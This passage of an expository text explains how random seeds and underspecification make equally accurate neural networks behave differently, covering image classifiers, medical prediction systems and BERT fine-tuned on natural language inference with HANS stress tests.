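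Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) proposed in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that barriers between separately trained networks arise in this way. Testing this requires finding the right order of units. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and the best order for one layer depends on the order chosen for its neighbours. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed practical matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin*. One reorders the units of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of A. Another matches units that produce similar outputs on the same images. With such methods, researchers have found networks from different random starts that become linearly connected once their units are matched.

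The algorithms only approximate the best match, and methods that use more computation sometimes find a better one. Any barrier that remains after matching is therefore an upper limit on the barrier under the best order. When Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to language models and to image classifiers built on the same transformer design, it found no useful reordering and left every unit in place.

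Alignment did not help with their CIFAR-10 networks either, as the barriers between pushed and unpushed copies stayed as high as before. Kwok and colleagues argue that reordering is unlikely to explain these barriers, because the same kind of alignment at least partly reduces barriers between networks with unrelated starts. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the search may have missed an order that would lower the barriers.

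It is easier to settle whether the networks compute the same function. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one digit produced two networks that disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Those two networks cannot be reordered copies of each other, though they might still lie in the same bowl after the best possible reordering.

Kwok and colleagues' comparison of the networks' internal activity supports the same conclusion. For each network, they recorded which of 1,000 images produced similar activity in the last hidden block, then measured how closely these patterns of similarity matched between networks. This measure, angular centred kernel alignment, does not depend on the order of the units. Pairs of networks separated by a higher barrier generally had less similar patterns. Their combined predictions also tended to be more accurate, as one would expect if they had learned somewhat different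 things.

### How long the scale of the starting weights matters

In their study of the scale of the starting weights, Das and colleagues used 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, with five training algorithms, five batch sizes and ten seeds for every combination, which makes 6,250 runs. They defined initialisation memory as the gap between the highest and lowest mean test accuracy over all the scales:

memory = highest mean accuracy − lowest mean accuracy

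A value of zero means the scale no longer affects average accuracy. For stochastic gradient descent without momentum, the settings made a very large difference.

| Setting | Memory with batches of 16 (points) | Memory with batches of 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 with strong weight decay | 0.3 | 0.3 |

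The hand-worked network with weights u and v shows why small steps preserve the effect of the starting weights. If the steps were infinitely small, training would never change u² − v². In a real step, with learning rate η and output error e, this difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − η²e². The first step had η = 0.1 and e = −0.8, so u² − v² fell from 0.09 to 0.0894. With a learning rate ten times smaller, each step would erase a hundredth as much, so even ten times as many steps would erase less in total.

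Das and colleagues generalise this into rough measures of how much forgetting accumulates during training. For stochastic gradient descent, they sum η² over all steps and divide by the batch size. At the lowest learning rate with batches of 128, this gives about 0.0007 after 300 passes and only 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why much longer training made so little difference. For weight decay of strength λ, they sum λη over all steps. This total was about 0.94 with λ = 0.001, which left 17.4 points of memory, and about 4.7 with λ = 0.005, which left less than one point. If only weight decay acted on a weight, it would keep about 39% of its starting value with the smaller λ and 1% with the larger.

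Forgetting is faster with Adam and similar methods because it builds up in proportion to η rather than η². Das and colleagues derived these rules from very simple networks and describe them as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about ResNets.

Even when training removes the effect of the initial weights' scale, separate runs can produce networks that disagree. Summers and Dinneen used a high learning rate, momentum and weight decay, much like the recipes that removed the effect of scale, and their networks disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images.

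### Lucky seeds on a finite test set

The variation can look important to anyone comparing two methods. Jordan cites Picard's (2021) finding that ordinary CIFAR-10 training runs with different seeds can differ by 1.3 points in test accuracy. For most of CIFAR-10's history as a benchmark, the best two methods were less than one point apart, so a lucky seed could easily have reversed their order.

To test whether some random seeds produce better networks, Jordan ran his nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, the shortest being zero passes through the training data. After 64 passes, average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. He then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some runs were better, those that did well on one half should also do well on the other. The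 top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the top run on the first half did not beat the average on the second.

This is because a run's mistakes on different test images are almost independent of each other. One test image got the right label in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, both images would get the right label in 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of runs. The actual figure was 21.8%. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the figure expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

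Some photographs are hard for every run and others easy for every run, so mistakes don't fall on images at random. The rule concerns the chance variation that remains once each image's difficulty is known.

If every run labelled the same 9,000 test images correctly and had an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right, the average number of mistakes would be 500, or 5%. The variance would be 1,000 × ½ × ½ = 250, so the standard deviation would be about 15.8 mistakes, or 0.16 percentage points. Over 60,000 runs, the best and the worst would differ by roughly 1.4 points. But every run would have an error rate of exactly 5% on an endless supply of similar images, so these differences would come only from chance on this particular test set.

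Real runs need not be exactly equal, so Jordan separated the two kinds of variation. For a test set of n images drawn at random,

expected Var(test error) = (1 − 1/n) × Var(true error) + (1/n) × V

Here the true error is a network's error rate on the whole distribution the images come from, and V is the variance between runs of the error on a single image, averaged over images. In the coin-flip example, Var(true error) is zero and V is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025. The second term shrinks as the test set grows, while the first hardly changes.

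The true variation between runs can be estimated by subtracting the variance that independent luck would produce from the observed variance. For the 64-pass runs, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The difference between their squares is about 0.0012, which leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 0.034 points, or 0.033 from Jordan's unrounded figures. For runs of only four passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one 0.52. Briefly trained networks therefore differ in quality, but longer training removes nearly all of the difference.

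Repeating the same training many times and keeping the network with the best test score is therefore useless here, because that network's expected accuracy on new photographs is the same as the others'. But a researcher comparing two methods still has to allow for the noise in the score.

### Why a useful ensemble needs disagreement

Jordan's analysis also explains how large this noise should be. It relies on the votes of an ensemble of many trained networks being calibrated, meaning that the share of votes for an answer matches how often that answer is right. For example, of all the images that 30% of the networks label as cats, about 30% should really show cats. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this property holds approximately in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*.

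In a task with two answers, "cat" and "not cat", calibration means that among images that a share q of runs label "cat", a share q are cats. A randomly chosen run wrongly answers "cat" for such an image with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly answers "not cat" with the same probability, so its error rate on these images is 2q(1 − q). Two randomly chosen runs also disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over all images, the disagreement between runs therefore equals their error rate.

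The variance between runs of the mistake on one image is q(1 − q), half as large. If the true error barely varies, this gives

Var(test error) ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is again 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of sorting the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, and its predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly. For tasks with more than two classes, he proved only a lower bound on the variance. Disagreement still equals error in those tasks, provided the votes are calibrated.

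The rule that two networks disagree on about as many images as each misclassifies fits the earlier results well. Summers and Dinneen's networks had an error rate of about 10% and disagreed on 10.7% of the images. By this rule, two networks that each misclassify 5.8% of the test photographs, as in Das and colleagues' standard recipe, should disagree on roughly 5.8%. That is half the maximum of 11.6%, which they would reach if they never misclassified the same photograph.

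Some variation between runs is therefore desirable. If all runs gave the same answers and were wrong on 5% of images, there would be no disagreement to warn of the mistakes. An ensemble's votes can reveal uncertainty only if its members differ on the images they are likely to get wrong.

Averaging the outputs of several networks also makes predictions depend less on chance. Summers and Dinneen found that two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, two averaged pairs on 6.9%, and two averaged groups of 20 on 2.0%. Because training 20 networks takes a lot of computation, they also tried saving five versions of one network during a single run, lowering the learning rate to zero before each save and then raising it again. Averaging these versions reduced disagreement between runs to 6.1% without any extra training.

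Averaging an ensemble's predictions cannot correct mistakes that all its members share. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, networks had an error rate of 10% and two networks disagreed on 10.7% of the images, so both must have been wrong on at least 4.6% of them. At least 46% of the images that one network got wrong were therefore also misclassified by the other.

### Where equal accuracy stops being reassuring

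Runs with almost the same accuracy can label a particular photograph differently, depending on the seed. For example, 36.2% of Jordan's runs labelled one image correctly. The mistakes may average out for a shop that sorts millions of product photographs, but not for a person whose single application or medical scan is the input.

True accuracy is not stable in every kind of training. Jordan trained two sizes of the language model BERT further, 1,000 times each, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so keeping the best of several runs can be worthwhile with the larger model. Image classifiers can also become unstable when the training steps are too large. Doubling the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 raised the spread of CIFAR-10 test scores only from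 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in the networks' true accuracy rose fivefold.

The more important limit is that Jordan's CIFAR-10 result applies only to new photographs from the same distribution as the training set. To see what happens with other kinds, he trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and tested them all on five sets of images.

| Test images | Estimated true standard deviation between runs (points) |
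|---|---|
| ImageNet's own held-out photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a set that differs from the training photographs | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like pictures | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The same 1,000 networks are almost equally accurate on familiar photographs but differ noticeably on sketches, where the variance in accuracy is about 57 times as large. The standard deviation on sketches is still modest, at 0.257 points, so the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by a little over one point. Much of the trouble with unfamiliar images may come from mistakes that all runs share, which the variance between runs does not measure.

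Jordan links the result to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who studied a simple linear classifier. When test inputs have features that never occurred in training, the data do not determine the weights for those features, so the classifier's answers depend more on the initialisation. The two-weight model behaved the same way at the input (1, 0). Jordan's experiment is consistent with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the whole seed varied between his runs. He leaves open why the variation grows in deep networks.

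The benefit of a lucky seed also depended on the kind of image. Runs that scored higher on ImageNet-Sketch tended to score higher on ImageNet-R, but scores on one accounted for only 14% of the variance in scores on the other. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet had no detectable relation, so choosing the seed with the best ImageNet-Sketch score would not have improved the ObjectNet score.

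## Fifty image classifiers and three medical systems under stress tests

Jordan's 1,000 classifiers were almost equally accurate on familiar photographs but differed more on sketches. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier with fewer networks and harsher tests, and it led them to question the usual way of choosing a network. Engineers train a network, measure its accuracy on held-out data and deploy it if the score is good, a procedure D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline. If a pipeline checks only held-out accuracy, chance determines whether the network also works well with a new camera or a different group of patients.

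Their simplest example of underspecification is an epidemic forecast with two unknown quantities. One is β, the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible. The other is D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, and the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Suppose the early counts show growth of 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.2 and D = 10 fit the counts, because 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, but so do β = 0.6 and D = 2, because 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Each early case infects βD other people, which is 2 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

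peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

which gives 15.3% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value at which they started D. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by bringing in outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

The skin-lesion network that relied on surgeons' ink failed for a different reason, because using the ink improved its accuracy on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, engineers could in principle require the right structure without losing any accuracy on held-out data.

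### Retraining as a test

D'Amour and colleagues test whether a pipeline is underspecified by running it several times with small changes that should not matter, usually a new seed. D'Amour and Heller (2021) explain in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that the seed sets both the initialisation and the order of the training data. The researchers confirm that the trained networks score about the same on held-out data, then apply stress tests. Some tests compare accuracy between subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others replace the test set with one from a different source, or alter a single input in a way that should not change the answer.

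They then compare the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of scores on ordinary data. They also check whether ordinary accuracy predicts the stress-test score. If it does, the networks were not really equal, and a stricter accuracy check would have separated them. Finally, they look for systematic differences between the networks, beyond what luck on a finite test set could produce.

Training with new seeds produces only some of the equally accurate predictors, so this protocol can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues applied it to vision, medicine and language, and supported their argument with a theorem about a simplified network.

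### Pixelated photographs and unfamiliar settings

For vision, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One stress test was ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet's test photographs altered with effects such as pixelation and motion blur, here at the highest of five strengths. The other was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

They also tested 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network first trained on about 300 million photographs. All the copies shared the weights from that first stage but differed in the seed for the final training on ImageNet and in the type of initialisation, with ten runs each for zeros, uniform random values and bell-curve random values. Some of the variation between them may therefore come from the type of initialisation rather than the seed.

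| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 50 runs (points) | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 30 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
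| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s varied about 22 times as much on pixelated photographs as on unaltered ones. By these figures, the difference was one order of magnitude, although D'Amour and Heller write that the variation on some tests was larger by "orders of magnitude".

The chance variation expected from a finite test set cannot explain how much the networks varied on pixelated photographs. The set contains 50,000 images, and if a network's mistakes were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or about 0.18 points. The networks varied much less on ObjectNet, so D'Amour and colleagues compared that spread with the one expected if mistakes fell at random among the networks. The ResNet-50s differed by more than that (p = 0.002), as did the BiT networks. Neither group exceeded the expected spread on ordinary ImageNet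 photographs, which agrees with Jordan's later results.

Among the 50 networks, ordinary accuracy did not predict performance on altered photographs, and no correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, a sample this small could easily miss a true correlation of 0.2. The networks' ordinary accuracy also had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, which is about what chance would produce, so a ranking by ordinary accuracy is mostly noise. The clearest exception was BiT on ObjectNet, where the correlation was 0.47.

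Any two ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. Part of this difference comes from the kinds of object shown, because the networks already disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet's photographs of the 113 classes it shares with ObjectNet. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4% on ImageNet's photographs of those classes to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

The networks also shared many mistakes. Two ResNet-50s gave the same answer on 49.1% of the ObjectNet photographs, but each was right on only 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%.

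### What the fifty networks share

Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-50s by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 networks should reach about 25%, recovering only about 5 of the 56 lost points. BiT scored 36 points higher than ResNet-50 on the same images. It is larger and was trained on more photographs, neither of which depends on the seed, but the comparison does not show which of these differences helped.

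A failure common to all runs is not necessarily structural. BiT is more accurate than ResNet-50 on both clean and pixelated photographs, so accuracy on one does not seem to conflict with accuracy on the other. The 50 ResNets may share a weakness because they share an inductive bias, just as weight decay led every run of the two-weight model to the same wrong answer.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, showed how strong such a bias can be. They sorted the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups and added a fourth channel to the colour channels of each image. This channel contained random noise and a faint pattern whose sign indicated the image's group, so a network could solve the task from either the photograph or the pattern.

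A plain network of fully connected layers always used the pattern, which requires a simpler rule. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, used only the pattern when it lay along directions to which their architecture is most sensitive before training. When it lay along other directions, they used only the photograph, even though this gave lower test accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the directions by averaging over random initialisations, so these directions are a property of the architecture rather than of a particular seed. The results are averages over three seeds, so they do not show how often a single run behaves differently.

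Averaging the outputs of many networks helps, but D'Amour and colleagues found that even the average of all 50 ResNet-50s did not beat the best single network on pixelated photographs. They suggest that choosing a network may work better than averaging when stress-test scores vary widely. But finding the best network for pixelated photographs requires testing on them. Scores on different alterations were at most weakly related, so that network may do no better than the others on blurred photographs.

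### Eyes, skin and kidneys

The first medical system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained ten copies further on eye photographs from the United States and India, varying only the random initialisation at this stage. They tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored each copy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

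The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). But the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set. If the images were equally hard, the variation due to luck would be √(3,712/287), or about 3.6, times as large on the smaller set. The z-test allows for the uncertainty in each standard deviation, but it does not subtract the variation due to luck, which Jordan later did for accuracy.

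D'Amour and colleagues also compared how well the risks predicted by two of the copies matched the actual frequency of disease. The two copies matched it almost equally well for the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed for the fifth. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so this one pair shows that such differences occur but not how common they are.

The evidence is weaker for the second system, which recognises skin conditions in photographs. Ten copies of the network had similar overall accuracy but differed more on some skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to sunlight. To allow for the small groups, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and measured how much accuracy varied in random groups of the same size.

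| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for skin type IV suggests a real difference between the networks. If the four tests were independent and the networks did not differ, at least one p-value would be 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but D'Amour and Heller's later summary omits that caution when it describes how the seed affects results across skin types.

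The third system reads the electronic records of hospital patients and estimates, every six hours, their risk of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within the next 48 hours. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev et al., 2019) introduced it. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Hospitals measure it routinely in most patients in the morning, and at other times often because a patient needs closer monitoring. As a result, 6.2% of the samples taken between midnight and 6 a.m. coincided with kidney injury, compared with 9.2% of those taken after 6 p.m., although the condition is about equally common at all hours. A network can use the time of a test to predict kidney injury, but this may fail at a hospital that tests on a different schedule.

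D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed all blood tests outside a basic panel of seven. Their score, which is higher when a network catches more real cases with fewer false alarms, fell by one to two points on average. The gap between the best and worst networks grew from about 1.2 points to 1.8, averaged over the four periods of the day.

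Most of that gap is between networks of different designs. Among five networks of the same design, it averaged 0.3 to 0.4 points on the original records and 0.5 to 0.7 on the altered ones. The seed seems to affect how strongly a network relies on hospital routine, but the design matters more.

The seed has a clearer effect on which patients receive a warning. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the seed. When they moved early-morning records to the evening and removed the extra blood tests, one network lost 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663, with only 646 lost from both. The losses affected fewer than 1% of the roughly 333,000 early-morning records with a creatinine test, but in every case the patient's creatinine values had not changed.

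Another network, trained without the time stamp, scored 36.8 on ordinary records. The 15 original networks had scored between 34.6 and 36.6, so good accuracy does not require the time stamp. But a small predictor attached to the new network could still predict the time of day with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records also indicate it.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing input variables arbitrarily, using 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so often that they are nearly interchangeable, so the researchers grouped them into 129 clusters and, for 999 of the models, picked one variant per cluster at random. The models did about equally well on British people who were not in the training data, but their performance varied much more on a "non-British" group. The models' rankings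 in the two groups were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.135.

D'Amour and Heller recommend that anyone planning to use a trained model first define stress tests for it. Medical researchers already do a version of this, called external validation, when they test a model on data from outside the original study. A good result applies only to the network tested, so a hospital that retrains its model with a new seed has to test it again. If every seed gives a network with the same weakness, stress tests can be used to reject them all but not to find a better one.

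### Training networks to differ on purpose

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for better networks by training several at once and forcing them to use different features. For each network they computed the input gradient g, which lists how fast the output changes with each part of the input. They then added a penalty to the loss for every pair of networks:

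penalty = (g₁ · g₂)² / [(g₁ · g₁)(g₂ · g₂)]

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the two-weight model, the input gradient is the pair of weights. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit the training data, and their gradients are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. One model uses only the first input and the other only the second. But (1.4, 0.6) and (−1.5, 3.5) also fit the data with a penalty of zero. The penalty makes the models differ but doesn't ensure that any of them is right.

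Images have so many pixels that networks can satisfy the penalty in useless ways, for example by each relying on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty on sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. They used unlabelled examples to estimate which changes those were.

They tried the method on collages of four small pictures. During training, each picture on its own indicated the right answer. An ordinary network learned to use only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four. It scored 99.8% on the test where only the digit was useful and about 50%, no better than guessing, on the tests where only one of the other pictures was. They also trained eight networks to differ from one another, then refined and combined them into models that averaged 85.4% over the four tests. Training directly on data from each test gave 85.5%.

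A more realistic task was to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in microscope images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Teney and colleagues kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4% and barely varied between seeds, so D'Amour and colleagues' protocol would have found no sign of underspecification. But when last layers were trained to differ from one another, some did much better and others much worse, and with the additional steps the best of 12 averaged 82.5%. The fixed part of the network already contained useful features that ordinary training left unused with every seed.

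Reaching these scores requires picking out the best model, which Teney and colleagues did using labelled images from the new hospitals. Accuracy at the original hospitals did not identify it, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the final test hospitals were enough to rank the models almost perfectly. A hospital could label that many before it starts using a system, but developers cannot label images from conditions they have not foreseen.

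### How large a lead has to be

Seed variation also affects claims that one medical-imaging method is better than another. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) estimated that such claims had more than a 5% chance of being false in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. Segmentation networks outline an organ or tumour, and the Dice score measures from 0 to 1 how well the outline overlaps with an expert's.

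Their calculation allowed for the limited number of test cases but not for the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it. For two segmentation methods A and B tested on n cases, the standard error SE of the difference in score is given by

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s is the standard deviation of a method's score across cases, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Sanchez and colleagues used s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01. The lead required to keep the risk of a false claim below 5% is then roughly as follows.

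| Test cases | Lead required without seed variation | Lead required with seed variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Adding test cases shrinks only the first term of the formula, so a lead of 0.01 is not enough, however many test cases there are. For classification, Sanchez and colleagues found that with fewer than 300 test cases, even a lead of 6 percentage points can carry more than a 5% risk.

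The figures from Sanchez and colleagues are probably too pessimistic for large test sets. They took δ from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where it ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. By Jordan's analysis, much of the variation on so few cases may be due to chance and would shrink on a larger set, but the formula keeps δ fixed. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the risk for this reason, although they expect variation within subgroups of patients to remain substantial. The seed terms also matter only for claims about methods, so a hospital choosing between two finished networks can ignore them and needs only enough test cases.

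### Newer systems, fewer seeds

Several papers from 2026 report seed variation in newer vision systems, though usually for only two or three seeds. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about musical videos. Three runs had nearly the same validation loss, between 0.198 and 0.207, but test accuracies of 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%. Most of the difference came from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%. Average accuracy can therefore hide a weakness that depends on the seed.

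In other systems the seed affects the size of a change but not its direction. *VLA-Retain* (2026) adapted two robot-control models to a new camera view and measured how this affected their performance on other kinds of test. Across three seeds, one model got worse by 4.0, 5.0 and 7.1 points, while the other improved by 1.9, 3.8 and 1.2 points.

The seed can also shift the balance between false alarms and missed detections. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined networks that detect flaws such as air bubbles in microscope slides. Two runs that differed only in the seed raised false alarms on 4.15% and 2.82% of clean material, and also differed in how many real flaws they caught. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests not reporting differences smaller than about twice the standard deviation between seeds.

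*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports by far the largest variation. It measures how often one can prove that no small change to an input will alter a network's answer. Over ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 50 ResNet-50s in Picard's earlier study.

Three seeds are too few to show that seed variation is small. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of a vision system differed by only 0.03 points on average over three seeds, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to 1.7. Some medical papers use only one seed. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) acknowledges its single seed as a limitation and recommends at least five.

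*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of eye photographs, trained its classifiers with three seeds. On 656 images from its own test set, accuracy varied between seeds by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The study used only one of the three seeds for images from other sources, where D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that seeds matter more.

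## A hundred copies of BERT: the same score, different rules

The stress tests on photographs and hospital records showed that networks with equal scores could behave differently, but revealed little about what rule each network had learned. This is easier to find out with language, because researchers can write sentences on which two particular rules give opposite answers.

Much of this work uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden words in text from Wikipedia and thousands of books. In fine-tuning, engineers attach a small classifier to the pretrained network and train both on labelled examples of one task. Pretraining is expensive, so most users download the same pretrained weights, and only the classifier starts from random values. In BERT-base, the smaller version, a classifier with three possible answers has 768 ×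 3 = 2,304 weights, while the pretrained part has about 110 million.

One common task is natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI is a large standard collection of such pairs.

### How word overlap passes for meaning

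The premise "the doctor visited the lawyer on Monday" entails the hypothesis "the doctor visited the lawyer". A network can classify this pair correctly by representing who visited whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The second method fails on "the lawyer visited the doctor", which uses the same words but does not follow from the premise. In the MNLI dataset, pairs with a lot of overlap tend to be entailments, so the shortcut lowers accuracy only a little on an ordinary held-out test.

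McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a stress test called HANS to detect this shortcut and two narrower ones. One treats any unbroken string of words from the premise as entailed, so "the doctor near the actor danced" would entail "the actor danced". The other treats any complete grammatical part of the premise as entailed, so "if the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "the artist slept". For each shortcut, HANS has pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs on which it gives the wrong one. The only answers are "entailment" and "non-entailment", so guessing scores 50%. A network that always follows the shortcut scores 100% on the pairs where it works and 0% on the pairs where it fails.

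### A hundred fine-tunings

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The random seed determined the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out pairs. Their scores varied far more on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

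| Type of pair | Premise and false conclusion | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The lawyer near the doctor called the nurses → The nurses called the doctor | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurses called the lawyer who the doctor helped → The lawyer called the doctor | 9% | 33% | 67% |
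| Conjunction | The nurses called the doctor and the lawyer → The doctor called the lawyer | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The doctor was visited by the lawyer → The doctor visited the lawyer | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Some seeds gave better results on four of the five types, but no seed helped with passives. Even on swaps, the best of the 100 networks scored only 16 points above chance, and the average network scored far below chance. On the pairs that expose the two narrower shortcuts, average accuracy was 5% and 13%. The seed therefore affected how badly a network failed on some constructions, but most of the failure was common to all the runs.

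The wide range on swaps contrasts with Jordan's finding that a CIFAR-10 network's mistakes on different photographs are almost independent and so average out. Swapped sentences all have the same structure, and one rule can decide them all. For a long test whose examples are equally difficult, the variance between runs is approximately

Var(score) ≈ ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is the average accuracy and ρ is the average correlation between a run's success on one example and its success on another. For swaps, p is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so ρ is about 0.19. With independent mistakes, ρ would be zero.

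The networks labelled ordinary pairs very similarly. Any two agreed on 93.1% of them on average, and all 100 mislabelled the same 526. Some of the collection's labels for those 526 pairs are questionable, but others are not, and McCoy and colleagues could not explain why no network labelled "Clearly, yes" as entailing "Obviously, the answer is yes".

Two CIFAR-10 networks disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. The BERT copies each misclassified about 16% of the pairs, but two copies disagreed on only 6.9%, so at least 78% of one copy's mistakes were also made by the other. The shared pretrained weights and the faulty labels are likely reasons. Checking where fine-tuned copies disagree would therefore miss many errors that the same check might reveal in networks trained from scratch.

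### Two seeds, one for each stage

McCoy and colleagues suspected that also repeating the pretraining would make the networks vary more. In their work on underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, from five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times on MNLI. The 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary pairs. Their ranking on those pairs was almost unrelated to their ranking on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07 and a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27.

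To separate the effects of the two seeds, D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five groups with the variation inside them:

F = 20 × (variance of the five group averages) / (average variance within a group)

An average of 20 runs has a twentieth of the variance of a single run, so F should be close to 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. A larger F means that networks from the same pretraining resemble one another. The estimated share of the total variance that comes from the pretraining seed is (F − 1)/(F + 19).

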